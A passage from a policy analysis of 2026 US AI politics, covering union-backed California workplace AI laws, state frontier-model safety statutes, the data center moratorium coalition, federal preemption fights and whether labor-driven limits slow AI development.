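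Members who did want restrictions were often thinking of something other than layoffs. Copyright and the protection of creative work and the media made up 36.1% of this category, safeguards against displacement 27.2%, and rules on software that manages workers, together with human oversight, only 13.0%. Copyright can protect incumbent workers too, since it may force a company to pay musicians and writers before it trains a competitor on their work. If both of the larger topics count, incumbents' interests account for about 63% of the calls for restriction, but only about 14% of all the proposed responses. (The topics come from an exploratory analysis, so these shares are rough.)

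The study excluded every speech about AI that did not concern work, so it can't show whether fear for jobs produces more limits than fear of accidents. But it does count against one version of the origin claim, that parties compete for threatened workers' votes by promising to hold AI back, because most parties are not doing that yet.

### What California's unions won

Unions have had more success in California. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed five union-backed bills on AI in the workplace and in health care. In a press release, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) celebrated these and three other AI bills he had signed earlier in the year. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, said that unions had shown Americans how to "fight back and win against AI taking over our jobs and workplaces".

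Unions sponsored all eight laws. This is weaker evidence for the claim about where the limits came from than it looks, because a union federation's list of its own victories would consist of bills that unions backed. The texts of the laws show more reliably what the unions got, and most are more modest than the press release suggests.

#### Rules for software that manages workers

Senate Bill (SB) 947 restricts how employers use automated systems to discipline and fire workers. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely *solely* on such a system for these decisions. An employer who relies on one *primarily* must have a person corroborate the result. The employer must also notify the worker in writing and, if she asks, describe the data about her that the system used. Each violation carries a $500 penalty. A union contract can waive the law if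 it provides its own protection from management by algorithm.

This is a human-decision rule, but it is easy to satisfy because the person who corroborates the result may use the same data that produced it. A manager could confirm a low productivity score by looking up the numbers behind it. The rule also doesn't stop employers from replacing workers with machines. From July 2027, a warehouse may not let software alone fire a worker for being slow, but it may still lay her off because a robot can do her job.

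Newsom had vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, in 2025. That bill also covered hiring and promotion. According to the trade publication HR Dive, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". The law firm Crowell & Moring describes SB 947 as an update that addresses the concerns in his veto letter. SB 947 leaves out hiring and promotion and requires notice only after a decision.

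The legislature then weakened the bill further. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that the bill no longer lets workers sue employers themselves, and that it now gives them only a description of the past 12 months of their data instead of a copy. A late amendment replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed most references to "deactivation", the term for an app company closing a driver's account. These changes probably exclude many gig workers, whom companies treat as independent contractors. The Teamsters, who co-sponsored the bill, may therefore have lost the part that mattered most to drivers.

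SB 951 is a disclosure rule. California already required an employer to give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more people at a large workplace. If AI or other automation is a substantial cause, the notice must now give the number of jobs lost to the technology, the tasks it will take over and the type of system, according to GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). The state will publish summaries and report on how AI affects hiring by January 2028.

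The federation had wanted much more. In April, the bill would have required employers to give 90 days' notice, keep the affected workers during that time and report when technology disrupted their hiring, according to the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 951* (2026). Reuters (2026) reported that by June the bill required only a separate 60-day notice for layoffs caused entirely by AI. The final law also covers layoffs partly caused by AI, but it only adds information to a notice that employers already had to send. Employers can also easily avoid the requirement by blaming the layoffs on something else.

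The stated reason for SB 951 was that policymakers lacked reliable data on when and where AI was causing layoffs, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026). Better data would help anyone who wants to know whether AI is replacing workers, including people who expect to find that it isn't. It would also help unions argue for stronger limits later.

The other two workplace laws restrict surveillance, and both are narrow. AB 1331 stops employers from monitoring employees in workplace bathrooms. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) shows that it applies whether or not the surveillance uses AI. The law has exceptions for some badges and alarms. An earlier version covered more areas and off-duty hours, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331*. AB 1883 bans AI tools that infer employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems.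 The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) still lets employers use surveillance tools "to ensure safety", which could become a large exception if courts read it broadly.

#### Work that only people may do

The remaining four laws deal with AI as a rival to workers. AB 1979, which the California Nurses Association sponsored, bars hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from letting AI independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed professional, or direct unlicensed staff in performing one. When AI advises on a patient's care, these providers must take reasonable steps to let the professional exercise independent judgment. Software may still send reminders and handle routine paperwork, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026).

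This law combines a human-decision rule with a replacement ban for licensed work. It is narrower than the version described in the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' April *Bill Analysis* (2026), which would have prohibited AI for any task that replaces a licensed professional's judgment. Hospitals had objected to the May version. Writing for the California Hospital Association, Farouk (2026) argued in *AB 1979 (Bonta)* that AI saves lives by detecting disease early and gives clinicians more time for patients.

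The nurses argued for the bill on safety grounds. In a statement from National Nurses United, the national union to which the California association belongs, a nurse said that she and her colleagues catch errors every day before they reach patients. That is a plausible reason to keep a nurse involved, and the union also gains from the rule. The bill had support outside the union too, from the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists and clinical social workers. But AB 1979 sets no standard of accuracy that an AI system could meet to take over a task. The rule therefore looks labor-driven by Yandle's test, although a legislature might also leave out such a standard to keep the rule simple.

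Two laws concern teachers. SB 928 requires the instructor of record for every course at California State University (Cal State) to be a person, and requires the same of its librarians, counselors and coaches. The office of Senator Sabrina Cervantes, the bill's author, quotes Gonzalez giving both reasons for it, to "protect good union jobs and preserve the human element" in education. AB 2148 defines every employee and contractor in the state's public schools as a "natural person". Its author, Al Muratsuchi, wanted to protect educators from technology that "undermines their professional judgment or puts their jobs at risk", according to EdSource's *California law ensures humans, not AI, are teaching K-12 students* (2026).

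Both are narrow replacement bans that stop a school from appointing an AI system to a post but don't protect the number of posts. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 928* (2026), Cal State employees may use AI to help serve students, so the university could give one professor more students and software to help teach them. The single short section reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2148* (2026) doesn't stop a school district from subscribing to an AI tutor and then hiring fewer teachers. The first draft of AB 2148 would also have let educators refuse to use educational technology and prevented employers from using AI-generated information to discipline them, according to the Assembly Committee on Education's *AB 2148* (2026). EdSource reports that legislators cut these parts because they worried about how schools would implement them.

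Nobody voted against SB 928 on the Assembly floor or against AB 2148 in its final Senate vote, but 15 Assembly members voted against SB 951, which only requires employers to provide information. The votes probably differed because no employer was about to lose money on the two education laws. Zinshteyn (2026), in *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them*, found few examples of the university trying to replace faculty with AI. Bonacich's theory predicts this pattern, because excluding cheaper workers is easiest before they arrive.

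Under AB 1609, when a customer asks for a human agent, a business with more than $500 million in annual revenue must make a good-faith effort to connect her within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. The business also may not pass a chatbot off as a human. The federation's summary leaves out the appointment option and the words "good-faith effort", which are both in the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026). According to Industry Insider, the bill's author originally wanted a five-minute limit and settled for 15 after lobbyists asked for an hour.

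The Communications Workers of America, whose members include call-center staff, sponsored AB 1609. Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur's office presented it as relief for consumers from hold times and "AI loops" in *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly* (2026). Industry Insider reports that Zbur also expected it to help the workforce. The California Chamber of Commerce warned in *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026) that it would raise costs for consumers and might worsen service. The law doesn't say where the human agent must be, so a company can comply by hiring in another state or country, which would be a serious gap if the union's only aim had been jobs for its members.

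Only these last four laws protect workers from competition with AI, and two of them cover public employees. The other four deal with unfair dismissal, surveillance and lack of information, which would be problems for workers even if AI never replaced anyone. The California laws are therefore evidence that organized workers are behind many limits on AI at work, but weaker evidence that they act to keep out cheaper competition.

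### Bills in other states

New York's legislature passed an AI Labor Information Act in its 2026 session. Publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees would have to report each year how many workers AI had displaced, how many hours it had cut or added, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of it. The AFL-CIO, the Communications Workers of America and the Teamsters supported the bill, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). On 27 August, they were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it. One union leader called it a "break wall against the AI tsunami", which overstates what an annual survey can do. The survey would, however, capture jobs lost because vacancies go unfilled, which California's layoff notices miss.

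New Jersey's FAIR Act was still a bill in late September, when the state AFL-CIO began a public campaign for it. Pizarro (2026), in *Trenton Tackles AI in the Workplace as AFL-CIO Launches FAIR Act Campaign*, expects the state's politicians to move incrementally. The bill would require human oversight of hiring and firing, limit surveillance outside working hours, regulate productivity quotas and let workers challenge automated decisions. Public employees would also get a say, retraining and benefits when AI threatens their jobs. The campaign emphasizes on its website, *AI is changing the workplace* (FAIR Act NJ, 2026), that the bill "doesn't prohibit AI". Unions seem to think that a ban would struggle to win support, even in a state where they are strong.

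Illinois has gone further with therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently or talk to clients in their place. The maximum fine is $10,000 per violation. The state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers backed the law, and officials justified it by citing the harm that unqualified chatbots could do to vulnerable patients. Licensed therapists benefit from the law whether or not that danger is serious, but the danger is plausible, and most states already license therapists for the same reason.

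### Limits that came from safety concerns

Another group of laws covers the most powerful AI models and the companies that make them. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and protect employees who raise concerns. Nolan (2025), in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*, calls it a significant step in regulating AI. Its sponsors were policy groups that had no jobs to protect from AI, including Encode, a youth-led organization that campaigns on AI risks.

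New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar, but also requires annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require such audits (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

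In September 2026 California also adopted standards for independent audits of AI systems. Newsom said they would advance safety, transparency and accountability, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813, one of the two bills, according to Ramos's *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. McNerney also wrote SB 947 for the unions. A politician can care about both safety and workers' interests, so who wrote a bill is a poor clue to its motive.

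Newsom vetoed the safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 and later signed SB 53, a reduced version that omits several testing and safety requirements, according to EPIC, a privacy research group. He did the same with the union bills, vetoing SB 7 and then signing the narrower SB 947. In both cases, the legislator behind the vetoed bill returned within about a year with one that required less of companies. We can't tell from the final text how much the original backers wanted, because the governor and the companies helped decide what stayed in.

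The three main safety statutes mostly require developers to explain what they are doing and submit to checks. None gives regulators a general power to approve a model before its release. Like SB 951, the statutes are closer to disclosure rules than to bans. They apply to development as much as to deployment, unlike every union-backed law above.

The strictest limit on releasing frontier models, the most capable AI models, came from a company. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. He also limited development by delaying the next model's training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

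No union had demanded the pause, and Anthropic presumably loses revenue while it lasts. People who lose from a limit are more believable about their reasons than people who gain from it, which is also why British abolitionists were more believable than Charleston's mechanics. A company can still benefit from a reputation for caution, or from avoiding lawsuits over what its customers do with a model. But those benefits depend on other people caring about safety, so the pause would be hard to explain if nobody did. The pause's main weakness is that it depends on one company's management, which can end it at any time and cannot bind competitors.

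### Drivers, robotaxis and the same governor

Nurses and AI developers work under such different conditions that comparing their rules can mislead. Driverless vehicles allow a closer comparison, because in California both unions and safety regulators have tried to restrict them.

The unions have mostly failed. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed two bills to keep human drivers in heavy self-driving trucks, and their successor, Assembly Bill 33, had not become law when the state lifted its ban on the trucks. But in 2026 he signed all eight of the union-backed bills on AI.

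Cost probably explains much of the difference. Someone who already reviews dismissals can corroborate a software score in a few minutes, and a university that already employs human professors pays nothing extra to keep them as instructors. Requiring a human in every truck would remove most of the savings that driverless truck companies hope to sell. Olson's theory predicts that a few companies with so much to lose will oppose such a rule with determination. Newsom also had a less selfish argument for his first veto, since he trusted the department's experts to decide when the trucks were safe.

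Regulators restricted Waymo's robotaxis much faster. On 11 November 2026 California barred them from freeways. Several of the cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The company reported no collisions or injuries. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) describes the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

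The order's scope suggests that the motive was safety. It covered one company and one kind of road, and let the cars keep running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. An official who wanted to protect taxi drivers would have started there. The regulators restricted Waymo despite its good average record because they were responding to a specific and alarming failure, and a car that drives around a police roadblock could do so again.

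This comparison has its own problems. A heavy truck is more dangerous than a robotaxi. The truck bills would also have become state law, while a regulator can lift a freeway order as soon as Waymo fixes the fault, and restrictions that are easy to lift are easier to impose. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers may have gained some airport trips from the order, so a safety-driven limit can serve their interests even if they did not ask for it. Still, the state acted quickly once cars had malfunctioned, whereas it would not require a driver in every truck because of harm that might happen.

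### Who backed which limits

| Limit | Main backer | Stated reason | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 947 | Labor federation, Teamsters | Unchecked decisions by software | Discipline and firing | Signed; takes effect July 2027 |
| California SB 951 | Labor federation | Missing data on AI layoffs | Notices of mass layoffs | Signed |
| California AB 1331 | Labor federation, Teamsters | Privacy | Surveillance in workplace bathrooms | Signed |
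| California AB 1883 | Labor federation, Teamsters | Invasive or biased surveillance | AI that reads emotions or neural data | Signed |
| California AB 1979 | California Nurses Association | Patient safety | Licensed clinical work | Signed |
| California SB 928 | Faculty union, labor federation | Jobs and quality of teaching | Cal State faculty | Signed |
| California AB 2148 | California Federation of Teachers | Educators' jobs and judgment | Public school staff | Signed; takes effect January 2027 |
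| California AB 1609 | Communications Workers of America | Customers' access to a person | Businesses with revenue over $500 million | Signed |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | AFL-CIO and other unions | Missing data on AI and jobs | Public companies and businesses with over 50 employees | Passed; unsigned in late August 2026 |
| New Jersey FAIR Act | State AFL-CIO | Workers' rights, safety and privacy | AI in the workplace | Bill |
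| Illinois AI therapy law | Social workers' association | Patient safety | Therapy | In force since August 2025 |
| California human-driver bills | Teamsters | Road safety and jobs | Heavy trucks, then deliveries | Vetoed in 2023 and 2024; third not law when the truck ban ended |
| California SB 53 | AI policy groups | Severe harm from powerful models | Largest AI developers | In force since January 2026 |
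| New York RAISE Act | State legislators | Severe harm from powerful models | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | State legislators | Severe harm from powerful models | Large frontier developers | Signed; audits from 2028 |
| Anthropic's release pause | Company management | Misuse | Its own new frontier models | Announced November 2026 |
| Waymo freeway ban | State regulators | Dangerous driving | One company's cars on freeways | Imposed November 2026 |

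These are prominent examples rather than a full count, so the number of rows on each side means little. Unions and professional associations backed every limit that reserves work for people. The successful limits mostly cover nurses, therapists, professors, teachers and call-center staff, who were organized before AI threatened them. Freelance designers and translators have no comparable organization, though AI can already do much more of their work. Unions led none of the rules on how companies build and release powerful models. The claim that limits come from workers' self-interest is therefore about right for AI at work and wrong for the rest.

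The limits that actually stop a use of AI also differ in what would end them. Anthropic can resume general releases when its filters are good enough, and Waymo can presumably return to the freeway when its cars obey road closures. No improvement in AI would meet the California rules for nurses and professors, because those rules require the worker to be human. They can end only if a legislature repeals them, and the workers they protect will argue against repeal.

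## Alliances for and against limits

California's unions won most of their protections one occupation at a time. A national limit on AI needs far more votes than any single occupation has, so its supporters have had to find allies with different goals.

### The data center moratorium

On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centers. The text, Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and it also bans upgrades to existing sites. The ban would end only when Congress expressly ended it and had passed laws to ensure that:

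- the federal government approves AI products before release, so that they do not threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity"
- policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public shares in the companies' wealth
- new data centers do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies
- nearby communities can reject a data center
- data centers create union jobs at prevailing wages.

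Almost every group that dislikes AI can find its own demand on this list. That makes the bill easy to support but its conditions hard to meet, because Congress would have to settle all of these questions before anyone could build again. The bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, which partly addresses the worry that other countries would race ahead.

On 17 November, two weeks after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, several House Democrats urged passage of the bill at an event hosted by the environmental group Food & Water Watch. One of them, Chellie Pingree of Maine, talked about energy prices, the power grid, and air and water pollution, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Its sponsors can reintroduce it, but President Trump,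 who wants more data centers, could veto it.

### Why construction unions oppose it

Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, and other union leaders joined Sanders in April when he pressed for the pause. Two months later, at the federation's convention in Minneapolis, the head of its Massachusetts branch and other leaders made clear they did not support a moratorium, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*.

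Their reason was that data centers provide a lot of work for electricians, pipefitters and other building workers. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) cites an industry survey that put the union share of data center construction at about a third, three times the rate for construction as a whole. North America's Building Trades Unions, an alliance of construction unions, had record membership in 2025. In spring 2026 it announced partnerships with OpenAI, Meta and the investment firm BlackRock, then signed a labor agreement with OpenAI and Oracle to build the Stargate data center campus. In May the electricians' union urged its members to lobby Congress against any ban on data center construction.

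Other unions at the convention saw AI mainly as a threat. Jamie Brown, president of National Nurses United, told delegates that the billionaires promoting AI had "every interest in de-skilling and replacing us". In August the public employees' union AFSCME considered a resolution, *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), which complains that officials facing budget shortfalls use AI as an excuse to cut jobs and services.

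The AFL-CIO's delegates debated data centers on the convention floor. Shuler told Semafor that they had resolved not to pit workers against communities and had left with a unified approach. They easily passed a resolution telling politicians to choose between Big Tech's profits and "responsible and careful technological change". Another resolution, AFL-CIO's *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026), promises to stop AI from degrading jobs and continues to support the building trades. The federation stayed united by leaving out the one demand that would have taken work away from some of its members.

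Bonacich's theory has no category for these construction workers, who are incumbents in their own trades but gain from building data centers for AI that may replace other workers. Their interest in data centers may fade, because most construction jobs end when the building is finished.

### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both spoke at the "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington on 15 September 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, organized the event. The other participants included religious leaders, Hollywood actors and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026).

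Sanders and Bannon agreed that technology companies had too much power but disagreed about China, as Curi describes in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (2026). Sanders wanted a treaty with Beijing to pause the development of advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology. Their disagreement is a serious problem for any joint campaign to pause AI, since China is unlikely to sign a treaty with a country that is trying to cripple its AI industry.

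The event also drew anger from the left. World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) attacked Shuler and Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), for sharing a platform with what it called the fascist right. A week earlier, Weingarten had announced an agreement with Microsoft on AI in schools, which AFT (2026) describes as legally enforceable. Her union was also campaigning against the AI industry that month.

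Some elected Republicans now support a moratorium too. After his party's losses in November, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri urged Senate Republicans to act on data centers before they lost their majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). In February he and a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, had cosponsored a narrower bill that would make data centers supply their own power so that other customers' bills would not rise.

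### The neighbors

Local opponents of data centers have stopped more construction than anyone in Washington has. In September 2025 more than 100 people spoke against a billion-dollar project at a meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, and almost two-thirds of them mentioned water. The township then imposed a six-month moratorium, and the developer withdrew. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* cites an analysis that found more than 25 such cancellations nationwide in 2025. In November 2026 voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

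These campaigns limit where companies build more than how much they build. After one developer withdrew from Matthews, North Carolina, it pursued a similar project about a hundred miles away. The neighbors are also awkward allies for AI safety groups, some of which think the complaints about water are greatly exaggerated. Data centers do use little water compared with farms or factories, but electricity bills are a more reasonable concern.

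### The actors who backed a safety bill

California's vetoed safety bill, SB 1047, is the best test so far of an alliance between workers and safety advocates. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, follow a written safety protocol, submit to outside audits and be able to shut their models down. Its sponsors were Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action, an economic policy group. Safety advocates sought the support of SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, which endorsed the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

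SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047 even though the bill did not protect acting jobs and the union's 2023 contract already had rules on digital replicas. This is some evidence that workers may still want safety rules after they have secured job protections. The evidence is not strong, because an endorsement requires little from a union and the contract left actors exposed to wholly synthetic performers. Some members may also have hoped that any regulation would slow the AI industry down.

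Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 despite the alliance's support for it. Less than two weeks earlier, he had signed two bills that SAG-AFTRA wanted on digital replicas of performers, which allowed him to please the actors without giving their allies anything.

### Industry money and the race with China

The AI industry has funded both sides of the argument over regulation. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic may sincerely want those safeguards, but Yandle's theory is a reason to ask whether they would also burden its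 competitors more than Anthropic itself.

The networks' biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. They spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

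One exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost. Republicans did badly overall, so these results don't show how many votes the issue of AI changed. But they suggest that the industry's money could not protect its candidates from a hostile public.

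Opponents of limits can cite national security, an argument that does not depend on the companies' popularity. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there could not be a moratorium because China would overtake the United States. Trump made a similar argument when leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development, and he dismissed the industry's warnings as exaggerated. In that case, the government was more opposed to a slowdown than some of the companies it would have affected.

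### The fight over state laws

Preemption is the power of federal law to override state law. It matters here because states have passed most of the binding limits on AI in the United States.

The Trump administration has tried to get rid of many state AI laws without an act of Congress. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that would treat some state laws as preempted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute, and EPIC argues that the administration has no authority to preempt state law by itself. Pressure may still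 lead states to weaken their laws. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

The main proposals in Congress come from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June draft would have frozen state laws on AI *development* for three years and required audits of the leading developers twice a year. Labor unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

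Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act could also divide unions and safety groups. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly cover these subjects, so the bill would at least stop other states from copying them. But states could still regulate the companies and people who *use* AI, which is what most union-backed laws do. A union that cared only about its members' jobs could therefore accept the bill, while a safety group would lose the kind of state law it has been best at winning.

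At the end of November 2026, no federal statute broadly overrode state AI laws. Democrats will control the House from January, and Trahan now wants "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. That would remove most of the conflict between unions and safety groups, although someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. It would also give Leading the Future much less than the single rulebook it wants, so the election has made that rulebook less likely.

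### Leicht's three options

Soon after the first AI agents appeared, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, predicted in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* that jobs would come to dominate AI politics. He argued that safety advocates would have three options, each with a drawback.

Safety advocates could ally with workers and industries that AI threatens. These allies could bring votes and might support slower AI development, which would allow more time for safety research. But officials who favor AI would start to see safety advocates as enemies of the technology. SB 1047 has been cited as a precedent for this kind of alliance.

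Safety advocates could instead ally with disruptors, the companies and politicians who want AI to transform the economy. Many advocates share that hope and disagree with disruptors mainly about how easily the transformation could go wrong. But if voters turned against AI, they might also turn against the safety advocates who had allied with disruptors.

Finally, safety organizations could stay out of the fight and offer technical advice to anyone who wanted it. Leicht warned that politicians might then ignore them, since a costly measure such as a slowdown needs a powerful group behind it. Staying out also requires discipline, because if a few safety organizations took sides, the other party might stop believing that the rest were neutral.

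The 2026 elections make an alliance with disruptors look riskier than it did when he wrote, because the backlash he described has begun. But they don't settle the choice, since Trump remains president and a safety movement closely tied to Democrats would have little influence over his agencies.

### Does a broad alliance dilute the safety demand?

Safety groups have experts and some wealthy donors but few people. In March about 200 people attended what Understanding AI calls the largest AI safety protest in American history. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence through persuasion alone and need to ally with groups that have power of their own. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction risk, wants them to approach parents, threatened workers and data center opponents. Transformer's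 *The AI safety movement needs normies* supports this view by citing a survey in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI. If the survey is right, safety advocates have little to lose by campaigning with these groups.

Leicht objects that a movement that takes up every complaint about AI will end up dropping the risk of extinction, and that demands that draw crowds, such as data center moratoriums, are not necessarily good policy. The moratorium bill provides some evidence for his first objection. In March, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) presented the bill as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity" and listed the future of humanity among the things AI might threaten. In June, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez,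 2026) replaced the future of humanity with "long-term economic and social stability" in the equivalent list.

Sanders himself has moved the other way, toward safety. In February he met two of the best-known advocates of stopping superintelligence, and by September he was planning a bill to ban its development. This suggests an alliance can also make a labor politician care more about safety. But the labor journalist Brian Merchant said Sanders's comments on existential risk were alienating some people on the labor left. The two camps also backed rival candidates in a North Carolina primary in March. Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a committee led by a prominent safety advocate helped Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won.

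### Who would stay if the jobs were safe?

The table gives a rough judgment of who would still want limits if Congress guaranteed the income of everyone who lost work to AI.

| Group | Main demand | With jobs or incomes secure |
|---|---|---|
| Construction unions | Work on data centers | Already oppose a moratorium |
| Truck drivers | A human in the vehicle | Many would probably settle |
| Nurses and teachers | Professional control and secure posts | Would still want a say over AI at work |
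| Actors and writers | Consent, credit and pay | Actors' union has backed a safety bill |
| Data center neighbors | Lower bills and local control | No change |
| Populist right | Less power for technology companies | Would lose one of several reasons |
| AI safety groups | Control over advanced AI | No change |

Safety groups are most likely to form a lasting alliance with professionals such as nurses, who have reasons besides their pay to want a person to check what AI does. Even these groups may agree only about AI in hospitals and not about how companies train it. Drivers are less dependable allies, because the Teamsters have already suggested that they object to automation when workers do not share in the gains.

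The coalition around the moratorium looks fragile because its opponents can satisfy its members one at a time. A company can sign a labor agreement with electricians, negotiate classroom rules with teachers and pay for its own power supply. None of these concessions would make an advanced AI system safer, but each could lead a group that safety advocates need to leave the coalition.

A guarantee for every threatened worker would be expensive, and workers would have good reason to doubt that a future Congress would keep paying for it. That doubt may keep the alliance together longer than its members' different aims would suggest.

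## Do labor-driven limits make AI safer?

A limit may make AI safer even if workers and safety advocates back it for different reasons. The case that labor-driven limits do this rests on three claims: that limiting the use of AI reduces developers' revenue and so slows the development of more dangerous systems, that rules requiring human decisions keep people in a position to catch an AI system's errors, and that unions help enforce the rules and protect workers who report problems.

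### Would lower sales slow development?

AI companies pay for new models partly from sales and partly with money from investors, who expect larger sales later. Figures from Anthropic's IPO prospectus give a rough sense of how much a limit would matter. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion from July to September 2026. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

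If limits on AI at work cut Anthropic's revenue by a tenth and its costs stayed the same, it would lose about $9 billion a year, which its reserves could cover for about 16 years. Current union victories are likely to reduce its revenue by far less than a tenth, since California's nurses and professors may go on using AI. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and revenue still grew by 47%.

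The company's plans depend much more on future sales. It has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. If a law convinced investors that governments would never let companies replace most office workers, it could slow development considerably, even if it cost little revenue at first. No union has come close to winning such a law.

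Lower sales might even speed up research for a while. A developer that has already agreed to pay for computing power can't easily return it when customers use less, so it may train models with the spare capacity. Developers are also important users of their own systems. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. A rule limiting AI in hospitals or call centers doesn't restrict that use. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model probably slowed development more than any union contract has.

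### Do people catch AI errors?

A rule that requires a human to make the decision makes AI safer only if that person notices and corrects the AI's errors. Often people don't, because of automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it.

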